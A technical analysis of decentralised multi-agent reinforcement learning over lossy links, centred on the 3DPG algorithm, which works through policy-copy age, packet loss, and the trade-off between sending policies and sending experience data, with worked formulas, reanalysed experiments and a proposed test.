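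The guarantee can be very weak in practice. With D agents, the proof relies on a probability of at least (1 − δ) δ^(D−1) that one agent transmits in the backup slot while the rest are silent. The protocol calls for a small δ, but with five agents this bound is 0.00009 at δ = 0.1, compared with 0.08 at δ = 0.8. The age-based phase normally delivers most of the messages, so the low bound matters mainly when that phase fails.

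### Results for a finite number of steps

Convergence rates are known for algorithms simpler than 3DPG. Redder analysed gradient descent in which each machine updates its own block of parameters using old copies of the other blocks. If the age of those copies has a finite p-th moment with p > 1, the best step size in his formula is about n^(−(1+1/p)/2), and the error bound falls as n^(−(1−1/p)/2). Cutting the bound tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps if p = 2, but only about 100 times as many if every moment is finite. Long delays can therefore make convergence much slower even when it is certain.

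In *Federated TD Learning over Finite-Rate Erasure Channels*, Dal Fabbro, Mitra and Pappas (2023) gave a finite-time analysis of learning when links lose some updates entirely. Agents evaluate a common policy with linear features and send rounded updates to a server over erasure channels, which deliver each message intact or, at random, not at all. Dal Fabbro et al. proved that adding agents still gives a linear speed-up.

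A one-parameter version shows why. Suppose M agents estimate the same number θ\*, and each sends the server the update θ\* − θ plus noise with variance σ². Each update arrives with probability λ. The server adds up those that arrive, divides by M and multiplies by the step size α. The average squared error E then follows

E_{n+1} = [1 − 2αλ + α²(λ² + λ(1 − λ)/M)] E_n + α² λ σ²/M

For ten agents and a constant α of 0.1, this gives:

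| Success probability λ | Steps until the starting error has shrunk 100-fold | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.0053 σ² |
| 1/4 | 92 | 0.0051 σ² |
| 1/32 | 740 | 0.0050 σ² |

Packet loss slows learning roughly in proportion to 1/λ, but it doesn't raise the final error, because a lost update adds no noise. A single agent on a perfect link would have a final error of 0.053 σ², about ten times higher.

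Unequal links shift the final result if the agents' data also have different optima, just as they bias an average of partly received models. Suppose the best θ is 12 for agent 1's data and 4 for agent 2's, and their updates arrive 90 and 30 per cent of the time, respectively. The server settles near (0.9 × 12 + 0.3 × 4)/1.2 = 10 instead of 8. Giving more weight to updates from poor links again removes the bias but amplifies the noise from the worse link.

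### Constant step sizes and late updates

Many practitioners keep the step size constant so that agents can continue to adapt. The bound on the error from using an old copy is then L G β τ, which doesn't shrink as training continues. Halving either the step size β or the age τ halves the bound.

A late update can be worse than a lost one. Suppose a server moves a parameter x towards zero with updates that agents computed from a copy τ steps old:

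x_{n+1} = x_n − α x_{n−τ}

This converges only if the step size α is below 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)), where τ is the delay in steps. The limit is 2 with no delay, 0.15 with a delay of 10 steps and 0.003 with a delay of 500. Above the limit, x oscillates around zero with growing amplitude and a period of about four times the delay. A server with a large constant step size may therefore do better to discard very late updates.

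Old copies of a partner's policy are often less dangerous, because each agent still knows its own parameters exactly. Suppose two agents adjust their settings until the two add up to a target, each using its own current setting and an old copy of the other's. The same kind of calculation shows that they converge with any fixed delay if α is below 1. This protection weakens when an agent's reward depends more on its partner's setting than on its own.

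### Signs of trouble in a running system

Agents can check for outdated copies without sending anything extra. When agent 1 receives agent 2's recorded valve settings, it can run its copy of agent 2's policy on the same situations and compare the results. Differences larger than agent 2's exploration noise mean the copy is out of date. Agent 1 can also keep the previous copy and compute one update with each version. If the two updates point in nearly the same direction, the copy's age is probably not hindering learning.

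| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The newest copy's age keeps growing in proportion to the running time | The link is dead or blocked, as in the coin example | Relay through another agent, move the antenna or change channel; until then, learn independently |
| The copy's predictions miss the partner's recent actions by more than the exploration noise | The partner is learning faster than its policies arrive | Reduce the partner's step size, or send smaller policy messages more often |
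| Performance swings regularly, with a period of about four times the delay | The step size is too large for the delay | Reduce the step size and discard very late updates |
| Critic estimates exceed any possible return (not much above 20 for the filter) or weights keep growing | The parameters are no longer bounded | Return to the last good version, limit the size of gradients and penalise large weights |
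| The oldest stored tuple keeps getting older | The buffer is too large for the rate of arrival, or a partner's data has stopped | Shrink the buffer, and send the newest tuples first |
| Missing tuples cluster in certain situations, such as heavy flow | Losses depend on the state of the environment | Keep lost tuples in the sender's backlog and resend them |
| A parameter copy stays wrong although new messages arrive | The sender transmits only changes, and some were lost | Send current values, or send a full copy from time to time; with error feedback, treat unconfirmed changes as unsent |
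| Messages arrive on time, but learning has almost stopped | The step size shrank too quickly | Restart with a larger step size and a slower schedule, if the ages allow it |

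## Dividing the channel between policy updates and data

An agent should send new policies more often when its partner's copy is outdated. But on a link with fixed capacity, a slot used to send part of a policy can't also carry data. Redder and colleagues proposed a simple protocol for sharing the link between policies and data, and tested it with one rule for the split. In *3DPG* they left the analysis of this trade-off to future work, and Redder's thesis still lists how to schedule limited communication as an open question.

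### One policy, then up to k samples

Each agent copies its current policy and sends the whole copy, which takes ℓ successful slots. It then sends up to k samples from its backlog, which take d successful slots, and starts again with a new copy of its policy. If the backlog runs out early, the agent starts again immediately.

The only setting is k. Redder and colleagues suggest choosing it so that k samples take as many bits as one policy, but note that agents could fix any other ratio. The data share, the fraction of successful slots that carry samples, is d/(ℓ + d).

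An alternative is to send policies by the clock. In *No Free Lunch* (2021), a base station sends experience samples to a learner over a link that also carries its users' traffic. After every ten learning steps, the learner sends back its updated network. A sample takes 704 bits and the network 92,256, so one network costs as much as 131 samples. In a step that includes a network transfer, the number of samples that still fit is

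(link capacity in that step − 92,256) / 704

At 200,000 bits per step, the link carries 153 samples instead of the usual 284. A fixed schedule keeps the interval between policy updates constant and lets the amount of data vary. Under the protocol of Redder and colleagues, the interval grows as the link gets worse.

### Why the convergence theorem cannot choose k

The theorem in *3DPG* requires long delays to be rare, both for policies and for stored samples. With independent losses, one cycle of the protocol needs a fixed number of successful transmissions, and the chance that it takes more than m slots falls geometrically with m, though more slowly for larger k. The theorem therefore allows any fixed k that lets agents keep sending both policies and data, even one so large that a single cycle outlasts the whole training run. It excludes only the cases where an agent never sends data or never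 returns to sending its policy. Since the theorem gives no convergence rate, it can't be used to rank the allowed values of k.

The guarantee can still fail, however, depending on the order in which an agent sends its backlog. Suppose the link carries a third of all samples and the agent sends the oldest first. Its partner receives samples from step 10,000 at step 30,000, and samples from step 20,000 at step 60,000. The age of the stored data grows in proportion to the running time, which the theorem doesn't allow. Redder and colleagues don't specify an order. An agent that can't send everything should send its newest samples first and drop the oldest.

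### The average age of a policy copy

A graph of a policy copy's age over time is a sawtooth, and the survey by Yates and colleagues gives a general formula for its average:

average age = (E[D T] + E[D²]/2) / E[D]

T is the time that the last delivered policy spent in transit, and D is the time from that delivery to the next.

Under the protocol, T is the time that ℓ successes take, which is ℓ/λ slots on average. D covers d successes for the data and ℓ for the next policy, so its mean is (ℓ + d)/λ and its variance is (ℓ + d)(1 − λ)/λ². With independent losses, T and D are independent, and the first part of the formula reduces to the mean of T. The second part, E[D²]/(2E[D]), equals half the mean of D plus its variance divided by twice its mean. Together,

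average age = ℓ/λ + (ℓ + d)/(2λ) + (1 − λ)/(2λ)

The three terms are the time in transit, half the interval between deliveries, and a small increase because the intervals vary. A filter policy takes 16 successful slots to send. At λ = 1/32, if an agent sends only policies, its partner's copy has an average age of 512 + 256 + 15.5, or about 784 slots. If the agent also uses 16 successful slots per cycle for data, the average age is 512 + 512 + 15.5, or about 1,040 slots.

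Yates and colleagues derived the case without data in their work on erasure channels. The last term of their printed closed form is twice as large as their derivation gives, a difference of about 15 slots in this example.

Giving half the link to data therefore makes the policy copy only a third older. If f is the data share and the small last term is left out, the average age is

(ℓ/λ) × (1 + 1/(2(1 − f)))

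The second factor is 1.5 when data gets none of the link, 2 when it gets half, 3.5 at 80 per cent and 6 at 90 per cent. It rises only slightly as agents give data the first half of the link, but very steeply over the last tenth.

Sending each policy in one piece also lowers the average age. If an agent alternated between one slot of policy and one slot of data, it would deliver the same amount of both, but each policy would spend nearly twice as long in transit, and the average age in the example would be about 1,520 slots instead of 1,040.

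On a poor link, pausing between policy updates to send a little data can even make policies fresher. Yates and colleagues proved that starting the next update immediately after each delivery minimises the average age only if the loss rate is at most ℓ/(2ℓ + 1), which for the filter policy means a λ of at least 0.52. On a worse link, an agent whose policy got through unusually quickly does better to wait briefly, because its partner's copy is still fresh and a slightly later copy will be more up to date. Waiting lowers the average age by only about 5 per cent even for a policy that fits in one slot on a very poor link, and by less for longer policies.

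On a bursty link, agents should use the general formula with logged delivery times. Suppose three policies each spend 100 slots in transit, and the gaps that follow their deliveries last 100, 100 and 700 slots. The average age is 100 + 510,000/1,800, or about 383 slots. Using the mean gap of 300 slots instead would give 250.

### The water filter under packet loss

Redder and colleagues trained the two filter agents at success probabilities from 1 down to 1/32, for 500 epochs of 100 steps each. After sending each policy, an agent could send up to 4,800 valve settings, about as many as fit in the 16 slots it takes to send a policy. After each epoch, they measured the average reward over 1,000 steps without exploration noise.

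At every λ, the agents reached an average reward similar to that of agents with access to all information. They learned more slowly as λ fell, but the slowdown was minor down to λ = 1/4. Even at λ = 1/16, the final policies quickly brought the water level to about one half and held it there.

This is good evidence that the algorithm can cope with old policies, but the experiment hardly tests the trade-off. Each agent produces one valve setting per time slot, so at λ = 1/32, about 32 settings build up for every successful slot, and each slot can carry about 297. Sending all the data therefore takes only 32/297, or about 11 per cent, of the successful slots. Redder and colleagues intended to give policies and data roughly equal bandwidth, but the agents ran out of data to send long before they reached the cap.

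The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for the other links, which the paper does not report:

| λ | Settings that build up per cycle | Slots needed to send them | Average age of the policy copy | Policies received in 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 25 | 2,900 |
| 1/4 | 68 | 1 | 100 | 740 |
| 1/16 | 272 | 1 or 2 | 400 | 180 |
| 1/32 | 576 | 2 | 816 | 87 |

In all these runs, nearly every setting arrives, and only the age of the policies changes. The cap would start to hold back data at a λ of about 1/150, where policy copies would be nearly 5,000 steps old on average.

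Filter policies are so much larger than valve settings that sending policies is already extremely slow by the time data becomes scarce. A task whose two kinds of message are closer in size is a better test.

The experiment also lacks a run without sharing. One curve is labeled "No communication", but the text describes that run as having global information access, so it seems to be the ideal case. Both filter agents see the flow, the water level and the reward, so two agents that learned alone might do nearly as well, especially since most of the reward comes from keeping the filter half full. Redder and colleagues also report no repeated runs with different seeds for this task.

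### The landmark task under packet loss

The second experiment in *3DPG* comes closer to a real trade-off. It uses the landmark task over a link that carries 15,000 bits per slot, and sending a policy takes three successful slots. The success probabilities are e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and e⁻⁴, or about 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.018. According to Redder's thesis, the agents trained for 2,000 epochs of 25 steps with 10 seeds.

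At the lowest λ, the agents learned decent policies, though more slowly than with centralised training. They had only a third of the joint tuples, and their policy copies were often more than 500 steps old. At the other three settings, the agents consistently did about as well as with centralised training, or better.

The paper is not entirely clear about how much data each agent sent. It states that agents alternated between sending one policy and 33 tuples, and that at least 33 tuples fit in the time a policy takes. Since a policy takes three successful slots, the literal reading is 11 tuples per slot. At the lowest λ, a cycle of six successes takes about 328 steps, so 33 tuples per cycle would be only 10 per cent of the data. If 33 tuples fit in each successful slot instead, the three data slots carry 99 tuples, or 30 per cent, which is close to the reported third.

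The message sizes support the same conclusion. If an agent observes the relative positions of the three landmarks and its partner, each observation has 8 numbers and the policy has about 1,100 parameters. The policy fits in three slots at 32 bits per number but not at 64. At 32 bits, a tuple with two observations and a two-number action takes 576 bits, so a slot holds about 26 tuples. A policy would therefore use as much channel capacity as roughly 80 to 100 tuples, not 33.

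With 33 tuples per slot, the age formula and the amount of data work out as follows:

| λ | Data share needed to send every tuple | Tuples that arrive | Average age of the policy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 8% | all | 14 |
| 0.14 | 22% | all | 40 |
| 0.05 | 61% | 82% | 130 |
| 0.018 | 165% | 30% | 354 |

Only the two lowest settings limit the data, and only the lowest limits it severely. The calculated ages also agree with the reported ones. A copy's age peaks just before its replacement arrives. The average peak age is (2ℓ + d)/λ, or about 491 steps at the lowest λ, where about four in ten peaks would exceed 500.

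Redder and colleagues suggest that slightly old policies may even help, as target networks stabilise single-agent training. This is plausible because a partner's policy that changes less often gives an agent a steadier target. But the data arrived in full at the two highest settings, and the policy copies were at most a few dozen steps old on average. Those runs show that a short delay is harmless, but not which split is best.

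The formula also shows what other splits would have done at the lowest λ. None of these figures come from training runs:

| Data slots per policy | Data share | Tuples that arrive | Average age of the policy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 272 |
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 300 |
| 3, as in the experiment | 50% | 30% | 354 |
| 6 | 67% | 40% | 436 |
| 12 | 80% | 48% | 600 |
| 27 | 90% | 54% | 1,010 |

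Going from no data slots to three makes the policy copy 30 per cent older and brings in nearly a third of the data, while going from 12 to 27 makes the copy nearly 70 per cent older and brings in only another 6 per cent of the data.

### When to favour policies and when to favour data

No experiment has compared different splits on the same link, so the following advice is inferred from the age formula and the bound on the error of an old copy.

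An agent should first check whether it has to choose between sending policies and sending data. If a slot holds m tuples and the agent produces one per step, sending all the data takes 1/(λm) of the slots. When this share is below about one half, the agent can send every tuple and use the remaining slots for policies. This was the case in all the water-filter runs.

When the agent can't send everything, an equal split is a sensible starting point because it raises policy age by only a third. Whether to change it depends on how quickly the partner's copy of the policy becomes inaccurate. Each extra data slot per cycle adds 1/(2λ) steps to the average age. By the error bound, this adds at most about L G β/(2λ) to the error in an agent's update, where L measures how strongly that update depends on the partner's parameters, G is the largest gradient and β is the step size.

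The filter agents' actor step size fell from 0.0009 at the start to 0.000007 after 50,000 steps, so the penalty for an extra data slot is about 130 times smaller at the end of training than at the start. This favours sending policies early on, while they change quickly, and data later. Data remains useful late in training because it records how nearly final policies behave, whereas each new version of a policy barely differs from the last.

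The very beginning is an exception because an agent can't train until its buffer holds some joint tuples. A typical training batch is 128 tuples, and sending that many over the landmark link takes four successful slots. An agent should probably send a few batches of data first, then favour policies, and shift back towards data as the step size shrinks. If the step size stays constant, this shift isn't automatic, so the agent has to track how much its policy is changing.

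Policy updates need more of the link in tasks that require close coordination, such as the landmark task that rewards agents for facing the same way, because L is large in these tasks. In a loosely coupled task, such as the version that rewards position alone, an agent can tolerate an older policy copy and use more of the link for data.

*Cloud-Edge Training Architecture for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives some evidence on the effect of delaying only the policies. A learner in the cloud sent updated actors to a device at the edge, and the researchers delayed the actor packets to imitate bandwidths from 0.06 Mbit/s to more than 50 Mbit/s. Learning worked best at 5 Mbit/s and above. It took longer to converge at 0.5 Mbit/s and below, but reducing the bandwidth further within that range did not slow it more.

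If the same holds for copies of a partner's policy, they may reach an age beyond which further delay does little additional harm, and an agent could then use more of the channel for data. The comparison is loose, though, because the edge device used the delayed actor to choose its own actions.

In the same experiment, adding the newest sample to every training batch made results worse at most of the limited bandwidths. The researchers suspect this biased training when the actor stayed the same for many steps. Agents that send their newest tuples first should still draw training batches at random from the whole buffer.

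An agent can adjust the split as it learns. When its partner's copy of the policy no longer predicts the newly received actions, the partner can report this in a single bit, and the agent lowers the share of the channel given to data. If the predictions still hold, the agent raises that share, up to a limit of perhaps 80 per cent, because the policy copy's age rises steeply beyond that. Choosing which tuples to send, for instance the surprising ones, helps most on a poor link with few data slots.

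### A test that would settle the split

A useful test needs a link on which data is scarce but policies still arrive often enough to matter. The landmark task is suitable. With 33 tuples per slot, sending all the data would take about 50, 100 and 200 per cent of the slots at success probabilities λ of 1/16, 1/33 and 1/66. At each λ, agents would train with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent of slots given to data.

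All groups should have the same number of slots and the same pattern of successes and failures, so they send the same total number of bits. With 10 seeds each, this takes 180 runs.

When agents send only policies or only data, they need a way to reconstruct what they don't receive. An agent that receives only policies can work out what its partner observed from their relative positions, then run its copy of the partner's policy on that observation to estimate the partner's action. This estimate would miss the partner's exploration noise. An agent that receives only data can fit a model of its partner's policy to that data.

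Two baselines would add 20 runs. In one, every message arrives immediately. In the other, agents share nothing, to test whether the task needs sharing. Maisonhaute and colleagues included a no-sharing baseline, but the two experiments under packet loss did not.

Two more controls, run in a simulator, would show why a split works. The first delivers all the data but keeps the policies as old as they are on the real link. The second keeps the policies fresh but makes the data as sparse as it is on the real link. If agents learn as well under the first control as they do with a perfect link, but not under the second, data is the bottleneck.

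The test also has to keep bandwidth separate from the capacity of the policy network. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, showed why this matters for messages that agents use to act. In many earlier designs, one internal representation serves both as the message and as the input to the policy, so a smaller message also means a weaker policy. They kept the policy's representation at 128 numbers and gave messages a separate size. They then compared methods under a common budget:

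σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the fraction of the other agents that each agent sends to, k is the number of communication rounds per step (not the sample limit above), d is the number of values per message (not the number of data slots), and β is the budget. They varied β from 1 to 64 in powers of two, with four seeds per setting. Their method lost little performance at small budgets, while most of the other methods lost much more.

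When agents send policies, the equivalent mistake is to shrink the network to make messages smaller, because a filter policy with narrower layers might control the valve less well. The test should change the message size by varying the number of bits per parameter and keep the network the same. If a smaller network is itself an option, it needs its own run on a perfect link.

Canesse and colleagues tuned their method's settings at the largest budget and used them throughout. This could make a comparison of splits unfair, because a step size that suits fresh policies may be too large for old ones. It would be better to tune the step size for each split and each λ, using seeds excluded from the final results. Their budget also leaves out packet loss, headers, delays and message relaying.

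Relaying can change whether sending data or parameters takes less communication. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compares sending data to a central learner with averaging parameters between neighbours. The central approach needs less communication when every agent can reach the learner directly. But if messages pass through other agents, each relay sends the data again. For ten agents in a line with the learner at one end, one message from each of the other nine takes 45 transmissions. One exchange between all pairs of neighbours takes 18. A test on a network with relays should therefore count every transmission, not just every message.

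The relative sizes of parameter and data messages also depend on the learning algorithm. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) counts the communication needed for critic weights and samples separately. Each agent describes situations with m random features, which its neighbours can regenerate from a shared random seed, so it sends only m weights per neighbour in each iteration. With 200 features and 2,000 samples of four numbers each, it would send 200 numbers for the weights and 8,000 for the samples. For such a method, parameters use less of the channel than data, and the main choice is how many samples to send per iteration.

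The researchers should record rewards throughout training, because the filter agents ended up with similar rewards at every λ and differed mainly in how fast they learned. They could measure how many steps agents take to reach 90 per cent of the reward they would get on a perfect link. They should also log the actual ages of the policy copies and the share of tuples that arrive, to check whether the age formula holds.

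Finally, the best two or three splits should be tested again with bursty losses at the same λ. *CALF* (2026) reports that policies trained without regard to the network lost 40 to 80 per cent of their performance over real Wi-Fi. Training with simulated delay, variation in delay and packet loss reduced the gap by a factor of three to four. Those policies used the network to act, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they are a good reason not to choose a split using only tests with independent losses. A long run of failures both delays the policy and fills the backlog, and the first successful slots afterwards can go to only one of them.
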